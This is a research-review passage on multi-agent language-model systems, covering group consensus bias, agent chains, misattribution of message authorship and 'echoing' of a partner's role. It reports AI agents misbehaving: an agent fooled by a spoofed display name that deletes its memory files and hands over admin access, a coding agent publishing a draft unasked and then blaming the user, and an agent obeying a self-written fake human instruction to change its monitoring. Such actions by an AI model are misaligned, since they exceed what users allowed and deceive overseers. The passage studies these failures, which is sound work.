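A few early choices can decide the outcome by chance in a small group, but chance effects tend to cancel out in a large one, so a slight tendency in how the model responds to its recent encounters determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

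Interaction strengthened or created bias in this study, but neither word in the game was wrong, so the results do not measure error. If the model tended towards a false answer, a larger group might settle on it more reliably. However, real questions usually come with evidence, and the game had none. Flint and colleagues also simulated most of the game using choice probabilities extracted from the models, and every group contained copies of one model.

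Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents on tasks with right and wrong outcomes. Performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked with fewer agents. The best group size therefore depends on the model as well as the arrangement.

### Chains compared with one agent

The 500-run study of chains by Jamshidi and colleagues also compared chains with simpler methods. Lower error scores are better.

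| Method | Error score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.417 | 79.2% |
| One agent reasoning step by step | 0.398 | 80.1% |
| One agent with retrieved documents | 0.352 | 81.5% |
| Chain of three agents | 0.272 | 76.9% |

Interaction reduced error more than the other methods did, as measured by the error score. The chain had the lowest factual accuracy of the four, since later agents also lost some true claims. Giving one agent documents improved both measures, but that agent had outside evidence, whereas the later agents in a chain had only the question and the earlier answers.

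The order of the models probably explains part of the chain's advantage. The single-agent score almost exactly matches the average for GPT-5.3, while the chain ended with Llama-3-70B. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still scored about a fifth lower than a single agent on unsupported claims, with accuracy of 78.9% compared with 79.1%. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to have reduced unsupported claims with almost no loss of accuracy when the final model stayed the same.

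Some of that gain may come from making a second attempt rather than from using a second model. In another of the study's tables, one model revising its own answer reduced the error score from 0.418 to 0.371. The chains that ended in GPT-5.3 reduced the score more, which suggests that answers from other models also helped.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a much larger team of 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

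With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The team used about four times as many tokens but found nearly 13 times as many flaws, so token use explains only part of the difference. The team could also search anywhere, while the separate agents had to focus on the core code of each project. About half of the flaws the team found were outside that code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the methods were largely complementary.

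The experiment does not establish whether interaction raised or lowered error. Anthropic does not report how many of the agents' submissions were false, how many the reviewers rejected or how often the arbiter was wrong. The task also tolerates missed flaws, because an agent that misses one does not invalidate another agent's discovery. The split-task bound describes the opposite case, in which one surviving error makes the whole job fail.

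Agents had more trouble when they depended on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents each build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely sharing files, while Sonnet 5 shared files and still combined most of its changes. All the games were poor. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and the choice of model affected coordination more than the arrangement did.

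In another test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but this comparison does not show that discussion made the groups' decisions worse, because no member started with all the facts.

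## How an agent comes to misread who wrote a message

Agents that share information in a discussion have to keep track of who contributed what. Misattribution means attributing a message, fact or goal to the wrong source. An agent that makes this mistake can miscount how many others support a claim, obey an instruction that nobody gave it, or report another agent's goal as its own.

### Flux and its supposed twin

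The finding in "Agents of Chaos" that shared channels create identity confusion rests on an episode of about six minutes, when Shapira and colleagues were trying to trap agents in endless loops. They got the idea from an earlier accident, in which two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. But a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the owner had also misread who was keeping the conversation going.

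In one of the deliberate attempts, a researcher asked the agent Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux's own messages carried its Discord user ID, and when Flux read them back in the channel, it took them for messages from a second instance of itself. It concluded that the two were either one agent running in two sessions or copies "forked from identical workspace state". It then began posting its source code in the channel to compare with that of the supposed second instance. Ash recognized that Flux was reading its own messages as replies from "the other Flux", but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion on its own and ended the conversation.

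The label on the messages was accurate. If Flux had failed to read it, Flux would presumably have thought the messages came from a stranger. Instead, it seems to have recognized its own account and then looked for a reason why that account was writing to it. The reason it settled on was wrong but plausible, because OpenClaw can run scheduled tasks in a separate session and post the results to a channel. Two sessions of one agent can therefore write under the same account, and the user ID doesn't show which session wrote a message.

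Comparing source code could not have shown whether the other Flux was a twin or Flux itself, because the code would match either way. Doug and Mira made a similar mistake when they asked a possibly stolen account to confirm its own identity. Flux could have learned more by going silent, since a real twin might have kept posting.

A person in Flux's position would remember writing the messages, but a language model has only its context to go by. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model has to infer from a text's features whether it wrote the text.

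### Whether the failure needs a second agent

Shapira and colleagues call the episode "unique to multi-agent communication", but they explain it only by the return of Flux's own messages. A channel with one agent and one human could return an agent's words in the same way. Ash's presence may have made the error more likely, since a second Flux is more plausible where other agents are already talking, and each reply from Ash gave Flux a reason to post again. But Ash's presence was not enough to produce the error. In the next attempt, the same two agents relayed messages to each other for about an hour, according to the later web version of the paper (the original says nine days), and neither version mentions another supposed twin.

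Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported authorship errors with no other agent involved. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that these errors are a different kind of problem from hallucinations and missing permission controls. An earlier post, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes how Dwyer asked the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five, told itself that they were intentional and that it should publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

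Young, writing on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Code monitoring training runs in an unattended loop. Between checks it sometimes wrote itself a message labeled as coming from a human and then obeyed it, for example by changing how it monitored the runs.

These are anecdotes, and a user cannot easily tell whether the model misread a correctly labeled turn or the surrounding program gave the message the wrong role. Claude Code also attributed its own words to its user, not to a twin as Flux did. But the anecdotes show that an agent working alone can lose track of who wrote what. A channel that returns an agent's own words as incoming messages is probably enough to cause Flux's error. Researchers could test this by putting one agent in a channel with one human and returning the agent's posts to it in only half of the runs.

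### Role tags as a cue

The most direct cue to authorship is the role tag, which marks the model's own turns as "assistant". In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use it. They presented the same short, neutral text as an assistant message, a user message or a system message, then asked the model who had written it. The model had not written the text in any version, so the test measures whether a model follows the tag, not whether it recognizes its own prose.

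In 13 of 25 open models from 14 developers, the internal states for the user and system versions of a message were close together, while those for the assistant version differed. Only seven of these 13 models, and none of the other 12, recognized the assistant message as their own when asked. If the two abilities were unrelated, all seven would fall among the 13 by chance 0.4% of the time. The bar for recognition was low, since a model only had to answer "you" 10 percentage points more often for the assistant version than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the rest.

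Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lacked the internal difference, so it must depend on training. Li and colleagues conjecture that training a model to act as an agent produces the difference, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads.

They also edited the internal states of six models. When they gave an assistant message the internal marking of a user message, the models answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made models claim user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. In a number-guessing game, a message stated that its writer would choose the secret number. Similar edits changed which role several of the models played, even though nobody asked them who had written the message. Misreading authorship can therefore change what a model does as well as what it says about itself.

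The cue can depend on small formatting details. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to each assistant message. When Li and colleagues removed this block, the probability that Qwen3.8-27B claimed the message as its own fell from 79% to 10%, although it recovered to 63% when the model reasoned before answering.

A tag can also mislead a model that reads it correctly. Programs usually put group messages under the user tag, and if an agent's own post comes back to it that way, the tag indicates that someone else wrote it. A model that relies heavily on tags should then misattribute the post. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues tested single messages and not group chats, but it fits what Flux did.

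The tag also affects judgement. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn, but that stating they had written it had little effect.

### Names and position

Names can distinguish speakers who share a tag, but people can change their names. In another case from "Agents of Chaos", a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash and the researcher had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. Ash accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.

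Software that identifies speakers in recorded meetings works from voices rather than text, but it has a similar weakness. It can label speakers well within one recording and lose track of them in the next. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares commercial systems by their rate of word errors, including words credited to the wrong speaker. ElevenLabs had the lowest rate within single recordings, but on one difficult set its rate was about 30 percentage points higher when it also had to keep each speaker's identity from one recording to the next. For ThyVoice, another system, the difference was only 1.5 points.

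Models also use a message's position to judge who wrote it. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to tell system instructions from user text often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close a passage was to the start of the input. A model could therefore mistake an early message from another agent for the operator's instruction.

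### Style and familiarity

A model could also recognize its own writing by its style. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next word as they read. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. The effect persisted when the text appeared in the user's turn in Llama-3.1-70B, the model they tested most closely.

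Even with this familiarity, a model may not be able to say that it wrote a text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models can report when someone else has written part of their answer, but that these reports depend on a different internal mechanism from the drop in uncertainty.

Direct tests of whether models recognize their own writing have had mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below a 90% baseline and rarely answered yes. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews several more successful tests. In one, researchers found a direction in Llama 3's internal states that they could adjust to make the model claim or disclaim a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites another study in which models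 chose the answer they thought best, whoever had written it.

Lindsey also found that models can check whether they intended to write a text in their own turn by comparing it with their earlier internal states. This check is of little use when a model's own post comes back as an incoming message.

Style is least useful for telling who wrote a message when all the agents run on one model, as they did on Flux's server. Flux might have found Ash's messages nearly as familiar as its own. Giving the agents different personas may help a little. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had a model write as one character and read as another, the model was more uncertain than when it did both as the same character.

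### Two copies with different priorities

*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on misattribution between agents. In each of 600 episodes, two copies of one model read private cards about choosing a delivery service. In one episode, the card for one copy, Lambda, listed fastest delivery as its priority, and the card for the other, Theta, listed highest reliability. Both cards named the two participants and stated the priority of Robin, a colleague who took no part. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays.

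Theta then received Lambda's information in one of two ways. In the first, Lambda wrote a short reflection on its decision, and the software added this text after Theta's card, with or without Lambda's name. In the second, Theta read Lambda's key-value cache, the internal record a model keeps of text it has processed. This cache held Lambda's whole card.

Xu then asked Theta which priority it had received at the start. Theta might reasonably change its current priority after hearing from a partner, but its original assignment could not change. Xu therefore counts any answer that gives the partner's priority as a "misclaim". The table shows how often this happened:

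| How Lambda's information reached Theta | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Signed text | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text | 14.6% | 0% |
| Cache laid over Theta's own context | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache placed in front of Theta's context | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Cache laid over, counted double | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Cache placed in front, counted double | 36.3% | 72.4% |

When the text was signed, Theta never mistook Lambda's priority for its own, and it correctly attributed that priority to Lambda in 95.2% of answers with Qwen and 86.6% with Llama. Without a signature, Theta said it was now using Lambda's priority in more than 40% of answers, though it usually still recalled its own assignment.

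With the cache, Theta gave the $6 surcharge in every answer, so Lambda's information reached it. But Theta could also misreport its own history. In one episode at double weight, Theta wrote that it chose Plan Oak for its reliability. After the link opened, it wrote that it had chosen Plan Sage for its speed, and it gave Lambda's code word as its own.

The figure of 49% is about what Xu's design would produce if Theta ignored ownership completely, so it does not mean that a shared cache naturally causes confusion half the time. Suppose that speed beats reliability in 80% of answers, whichever copy holds it. Theta then misclaims 80% of the time when Lambda holds speed and 20% when Theta holds it. Xu gave each priority to Theta as often as to Lambda, so the average is 50%. The data from Qwen fit this account, since the priority of lowest cost lost 78% to 90% of its contests, whichever copy held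 it.

### Why a cache records position and not owner

A key-value cache stores a key and a value for each token. The key helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to that token, and the value is the information the token contributes. Both of Xu's models encode position by rotating each key through an angle that grows with the token's place in the text, so attention depends on the distance between tokens. The cache has no field for an owner, and Lambda's name, where it occurs in the text, is stored like any other token.

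When Theta reads the two caches together, each of its attention components (heads) produces the output

*o* = *o*ₒwₙ + *β*(*o*ₚₐᵣ − *o*ₒwₙ), with *β* = *wZ*ₚₐᵣ / (*Z*ₒwₙ + *wZ*ₚₐᵣ).

Here *o*ₒwₙ and *o*ₚₐᵣ are the outputs the head would produce from Theta's cache alone and from its partner's alone, and the head passes on a single blend of the two. *Z* is the total attention each cache receives before scaling, and *w* is the weight Xu gives the partner's cache. If *Z* is the same for both caches, *β* is 1/2 when *w* = 1 and 2/3 when *w* = 2.

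When Theta receives the message as text, it processes the message itself, after its own card and at later positions, so the internal states it computes can already reflect that someone else is speaking. The cache instead contains states that Lambda computed while reading a card that addressed Lambda as "you". This wording was not the main cause of the misclaims, which fell only from 52.3% to 47.8% in Qwen when Xu rewrote Lambda's card in the third person.

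Cache position mattered much more, at least in Qwen. In the first layout, the two caches occupied the same token positions. Xu then left the text unchanged but rotated Lambda's keys so that its cache ended just before Theta's first token. Among existing systems, Parallel Context Windows overlaps caches, while LatentMAS puts the sender's cache in front.

Theta still attended to Lambda's cache after the move. In Qwen at double weight, the cache's share of attention fell only from 46.0% to 42.6%, while misclaims fell from 95.8% to 36.3%. Shifting the cache by one or two positions made almost no difference, so the cards did not have to line up token by token. With larger shifts, misclaims fell gradually in Qwen but stayed at about half in Llama until the caches no longer overlapped at all. The move both ends the overlap and increases the distance between Lambda's cache and the question, and the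 experiment cannot separate these effects.

In Qwen, moving the cache protected Theta's assignment far better than it protected facts. Xu ran further episodes in which the two agents' cards stated different surcharges. The move cut misclaims from 53.8% to 7.5%, but Theta still gave Lambda's surcharge instead of the one on its own card in 42.2% of answers, down from 50.4%.

### Fewer misclaims without better attribution

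If moving the cache had helped Theta to tell the two priorities apart, Theta should have become better at naming Lambda's priority. It became worse, as the answers at equal weight show:

| Theta's answer | Qwen, cache over | Qwen, cache in front | Llama, cache over | Llama, cache in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says Lambda's priority was its own assignment | 49.3% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Says it is using Lambda's priority now | 48.4% | 6.5% | 49.5% | 5.8% |
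| Correctly names Lambda's priority as Lambda's | 17.3% | 12.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
| Says Robin's priority was Lambda's | 57.8% | 74.4% | 14.6% | 35.9% |
| Gets both assignments right | 4.7% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

The move made Theta less likely to answer any of these questions with Lambda's priority, including the one where that was correct. Instead, Theta more often named Robin's priority, its usual guess when it had no information from Lambda. Counting only misclaims would have made Qwen appear successful, although Theta got both assignments right in only about one episode in nine.

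Even how often Theta answered correctly about itself depended on the wording of the question. After the move, Qwen gave the right priority in 95.0% of answers when Xu asked what "you" were assigned, but in only 53.8% when Xu asked what "participant Theta" was assigned. When it had no link to Lambda, it answered the "participant Theta" question correctly 100% of the time.

After the move, Llama almost always said it was using its own priority, yet in 43.4% of answers it still claimed it had originally received Lambda's. Xu does not determine why.

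Asking the receiver, Theta, whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own did not help either. In Qwen at double weight, Theta said yes in 1.1% of answers without a link and in 96.1% with Lambda's cache linked. But it also said yes in 93.9% of answers when Xu linked a copy of Theta's own cache, which held nothing foreign. Theta's answers depended on whether a second cache was present, not on whose it was. Across both models and both layouts, they distinguished Lambda's cache from a copy of Theta's own barely better than chance.

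Xu tested only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on one family of invented tasks. Xu recorded which of four options the model rated most likely, so the study does not show whether a confused agent would also act on the wrong priority. Xu also used a custom link between agents rather than a published system. The comparison with text is imperfect because the text held only Lambda's reflection and came after Theta's card, whereas the cache held the whole card and never came after Theta's card.

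Most agents exchange text, so the signed and unsigned messages are the closest to ordinary practice. They were an easy case because Theta received only one message from one partner and never had to recognize its own message when it was returned. The results support putting names on messages, but they do not show that names would have prevented Flux's error, since Flux's messages already identified their sender. They also do not address how an agent can gradually take over its partner's role in a long conversation.

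### A witness that does not exist

Misattribution could make an agent too confident in a claim by making one source look like two. This is an inference, since neither Shapira and colleagues nor Xu measured how confident the agents were in a claim.

Suppose Ada reads the lease and posts that it ends in March. Her readings are right 70% of the time. The channel returns her post, and she mistakes it for another agent's independent reading. If she thinks that agent is as reliable as she is, her confidence rises from 70% to 84%, when it should stay at 70%.

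When Ada mistakes her own returned post for another agent's, she counts the same evidence twice. If Ben repeats her date, he may have glanced at the lease, which would make his agreement worth a little, but her own post can't add an independent check. She also can't expose the error by asking the supposed other agent how it knows the date, because she would be the one answering.

The counting model of debate by Choi and colleagues implies the same danger for an agent that reads only its own answers. Its expected belief would not change, but the agent would become more certain and harder to correct.

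Mistakenly attributing a message to a copy of itself should do an agent less harm than attributing it to an unrelated agent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If two copies were each 70% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.91, the value Fortuna and Bertalanič found for repeated numerical estimates, their agreement would justify only about 71% confidence. But agents may not discount agreement between copies in this way, and Doug and Mira did not.

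The opposite mistake can also make one source look like two. Suppose Theta mistakes the $6 surcharge from Lambda's cache for something on its own card, and Lambda then mentions the surcharge in a message. The message would seem to confirm what was on Theta's card, although the amount was only ever on Lambda's.

An experiment could test whether misattribution creates false confidence by showing an agent its own earlier answer in three ways: under the assistant tag, under the user tag with its own name, and under the user tag with another agent's name. If it does, the agent should become more certain when the answer appears to come from another agent.

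## How an agent slips into its partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "echoing" for an agent that abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's. Unlike misattribution, echoing is a mistake in what the agent itself writes or does next, so it can happen even when the agent knows who wrote every message.

In one conversation, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash was booking a hotel room for a customer. The hotel's agent offered to add late checkout for $20, which would bring the price to $160. The customer's agent replied, "I've saved that offer for you", told the hotel which room it would be getting, and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel's agent confirmed the booking without remarking on this.

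### The echoing experiments

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents. Three of the four settings were sales (hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies), and the fourth was a medical consultation. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer's model with three versions of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations. Some versions differed only in the amount of reasoning.

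Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a scoring rule. In the hotel setting, for example, the customer gained points by paying less and the hotel by charging more. GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had written a message that suited the other's role. If so, it identified the agent and the first such message.

Rates differed greatly between models, from about 5% to 70%:

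| Customer's model | Echoing in the three sales settings | Average turn of first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | about 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | about 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | – |

Echoing also depended on the setting. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by about 43 percentage points between settings. In the medical consultations, most models never echoed. The exceptions were GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini models (15–18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%).

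Of all the runs, 93.2% ended in a completed deal or consultation, so a test that checks only for completion would miss most echoing. However, the judge scored only the completed runs, so the study cannot show whether echoing makes a negotiation more likely to fail.

### How reliable the judge was

Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 91.1% of a sample of conversations, half of which the judge had flagged for echoing. The paper gives the sample size as 150, but its percentages fit 90 conversations exactly. If the sample was 90, they agreed on 82, and the judge was wrong about 6 of the 45 conversations it flagged and missed echoing in 2 of the other 45.

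On a further sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of conversations, but other judges flagged more (Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%). Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore suggest that their rates may be too low. The human check does not support this, because correcting the 28.0% with the error rates from that check gives a true rate of about 27%.

The same calculation implies that GPT-4o wrongly flags about 5% of conversations that contain no echoing. This hardly affects the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but false alarms could account for much of the 2–10% reported for GPT-5.

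### Whom the agent thinks it is talking to

Some flagged messages have another possible explanation. The customer's agent was booking "on behalf of a human" and had a tool for saving offers, so it might properly write "I've saved that offer for you" to its own client. When it wrote this to the hotel, it may have mistaken the hotel for that client.

The model's input could encourage an agent to slip into its partner's role, because the partner's messages usually arrive under the user tag, which normally marks the person an assistant serves. In one published reasoning trace, a customer's agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to "provide these details back to the user", although it could write only to the hotel. The judge's instructions list "I've reserved the room for you" as a sign of echoing, so the judge would flag an agent that made this mistake.

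This explanation is inferred from a few published examples and cannot explain all of them. One customer's agent wrote, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In a supply negotiation, a buyer agent running on OpenAI's o3 sent the seller a formal proposal to supply 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each. Both agents had clearly taken the seller's role.

### Whether echoing leads to worse deals

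Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing undermines an agent's objectives, but they do not compare the scores of agents that echoed with those of agents that did not. Their examples give conflicting evidence.

The published instructions for hotel customers set a limit of $150 a night. A customer loses one point for each dollar above the limit and gains three points for late checkout. If the agent in the $160 booking had these instructions, it lost a net 17 points by accepting late checkout for $20. But an agent that stayed in its role might have accepted the same offer.

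In a car sale, echoing seems to have helped the buyer. The dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The buyer's agent answered as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, and the buyer paid $1,000 less than the asking price for the car and camera together.

The agent wrote that it looked forward to welcoming its guest after the hotel had confirmed the booking at $140, when the price could no longer change. The echoing rate therefore measures how often agents lose their role, whether or not their clients lose money.

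### Explicit instructions and reasoning

Stronger role instructions did not eliminate echoing. The researchers tried three versions: a bare statement of the role, a description of how a customer behaves, and an instruction meant to mark the boundary between the two sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three, while results for the OpenAI models were mixed.

The third version was weaker than the paper suggests, at least in the hotel setting. It told the agent it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's success, but it did not forbid the agent from speaking as the hotel. It also said the agent was booking a room "for yourself", while later instructions said the booking was for a human. A clearer instruction might have worked better.

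Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that did not. The rate was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). Their reasoning traces rarely included a check of whether the planned reply suited their role, so more reasoning added few chances to catch the mistake.

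### Earlier studies and newer models

Researchers had already seen agents lose their roles in conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk for eight rounds, each given a different instruction, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. Across 200 conversations, the copy under test gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

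In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), agents played a prison guard and a prisoner. The study counted a conversation as failed if an agent spoke out of turn or switched roles. The failure rate ranged from 1.5% for the model Command-r to 90.5% for a Mistral model, over 400 conversations each. Because these rates combine both faults, they give only an upper limit on role switching.

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) measured a broader change, using personality questionnaires to see whether agents' answers shifted when pairs of them discussed 36 personal questions. Larger models drifted more, and assigning a persona did not reliably reduce the drift. The echoing study found no such effect of size in the Llama models, but it measured whether agents took their partner's side rather than whether their personality scores shifted.

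All the models in the echoing study date from 2025 or earlier. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) also reports echoing in conversations between a client and an adviser, with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. The echoing disappeared when each agent's history marked which messages were its own and which were its partner's, which suggests that poor labelling can cause echoing. Poor labelling is unlikely to be the only cause, because each agent in the Salesforce experiments already had its own version of the history.

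The closest evidence for models from 2026 is about drift in general. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school, and four models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

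Newer models can therefore still lose an assigned character within a fairly short conversation. But these agents stopped showing symptoms and did not necessarily begin to speak as the friend, so the result does not show how often current models echo.

### Training for the assistant's role

Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest three causes: models are trained on conversations with people, they tend to accommodate others, and early instructions lose influence as a conversation continues. The researchers did not examine the models' internal states or vary how they were trained, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence for each cause.

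In training, a model usually plays the assistant and a person plays the customer. A model playing the customer may fall back into the more familiar role. Consistent with this, customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents in all three sales settings. But the comparison is uneven, because the customers' agents ran on many models, including the one that echoed most, while the sellers' agents ran on only three.

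*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. Models played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. A model left its role if it then answered the question. GPT-4o did so 61% of the time and Llama 3 8B 37% of the time. A model built from the same Llama base, but trained to write users' messages instead of assistants', did so 6% of the time. Since the two Llama models share a base, the difference must come from their later training.

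The Llama 3.1 models also had assistant training, yet their echoing rates were low, so such training does not always lead to frequent echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that the details of training matter more than model size. That is plausible, but these weaker models may have failed to reach a deal more often, and the judge never scored runs without a deal.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible mechanism. The researchers recorded the internal states of three open models playing 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how close they were to the model's default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were close to it, while ghosts and bards were far from it. When the researchers pushed the internal states away from the assistant, the models took on other roles more fully. A hotel clerk is probably closer to the assistant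 than a hotel guest is, so a model playing the guest could drift towards the clerk simply by returning to its default.

An agent can end up acting like a helpful partner by returning to its default assistant behaviour, without copying the partner. In the sales settings, the two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour, because the customer's partner was always a helpful seller. The French and joyful agents are better evidence of copying, since neither instruction describes a default assistant. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also found that models shift each other's style in debates, and that some shift much more easily than others. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pairing a seller's agent with a partner whose role is far from an assistant's, such as a rude customer.

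### Accommodating the partner

Developers train assistants to be helpful, and an agent that tries to satisfy its partner may end up doing the partner's job. One customer's agent reasoned that it should "keep things flowing". In another test by Naous and colleagues, the assistant failed to answer the user's question and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the model trained to write users' messages.

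Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this tendency inside Qwen 3.5 9B. The model described the same 720 conversations once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. The researchers subtracted the model's average internal state on the assistant's side from its average on the user's side to get a direction that represents the user's role. The traits "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" were the most opposed to this direction, though only modestly. Pushing the model towards the user's role raised the share of conversations it would have abandoned from 48% to 67%. Playing a user well therefore seems to require being less accommodating than the model normally is.

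Two results from the echoing study do not fit this explanation well. A medical consultation is more cooperative than a sale, yet most models never echoed in that setting. And the buyer that named its own price for the car was not accommodating the dealer, even though it spoke as the dealer.

### Fading instructions

An agent reads its role at the start of its context, and the instruction may lose influence as messages pile up after it. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as conversations went on. Li, Liu and colleagues measured the share of Llama 2 7B's attention that went to its instructions. It stayed level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Attention and obedience declined together, but the researchers point out that this doesn't show that one caused the other.

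The task an agent faces late in a conversation, rather than the conversation's length, could also explain the late onset. Most deals took fewer than ten turns, so turn 7.6 falls near the end, when the two sides confirm what they have agreed. Confirming a booking is normally the hotel's job, and several of the published hotel examples come from this stage. Conversations with echoing were slightly longer (9.6 turns against 8.7), but that may be because a longer conversation offers more chances to echo and an unnecessary confirmation adds a turn.

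Repeating the instructions is a more direct test. When Leins and colleagues reinserted the full persona during the conversation, the symptoms faded 35–38% more slowly. Requiring agents to state their role in every reply reduced echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude models. Both results fit the idea that a role has more influence when its description is recent. But most of the drift in the ADHD study remained, so fading instructions are probably not the whole cause. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) likewise reports that having a persona's description in the context was not enough to keep an agent in character.

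Some agents also seem to slip too early for fading to be a likely cause. In the test by Naous and colleagues, models left the user's role already in their second message. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which echoed least, left it at around turns 3 and 4. With so few cases, however, the judge's false alarms could have distorted the averages.

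## Measures against false agreement

A designer can guard against agreement on a wrong answer before, during, or after the agents' exchange of messages. Many measures that protect agents from others' mistakes also make them less likely to accept a correction, so a fair test has to count both effects.

### Independent first answers

The simplest measure is to have every agent answer before it reads any other agent's answer, and to save those first answers. The saved answers show how many agents held a view before any discussion, and they preserve objections that discussion might remove. Each agent has to read the material itself, which takes more computation than having one agent read it and the others comment.

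*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) measured how much disagreement a discussion removes. Twenty-five agents with different personas and starting opinions, running on small open models, discussed contested topics for ten rounds. In a control condition, the same agents reread only their own earlier replies. The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one.

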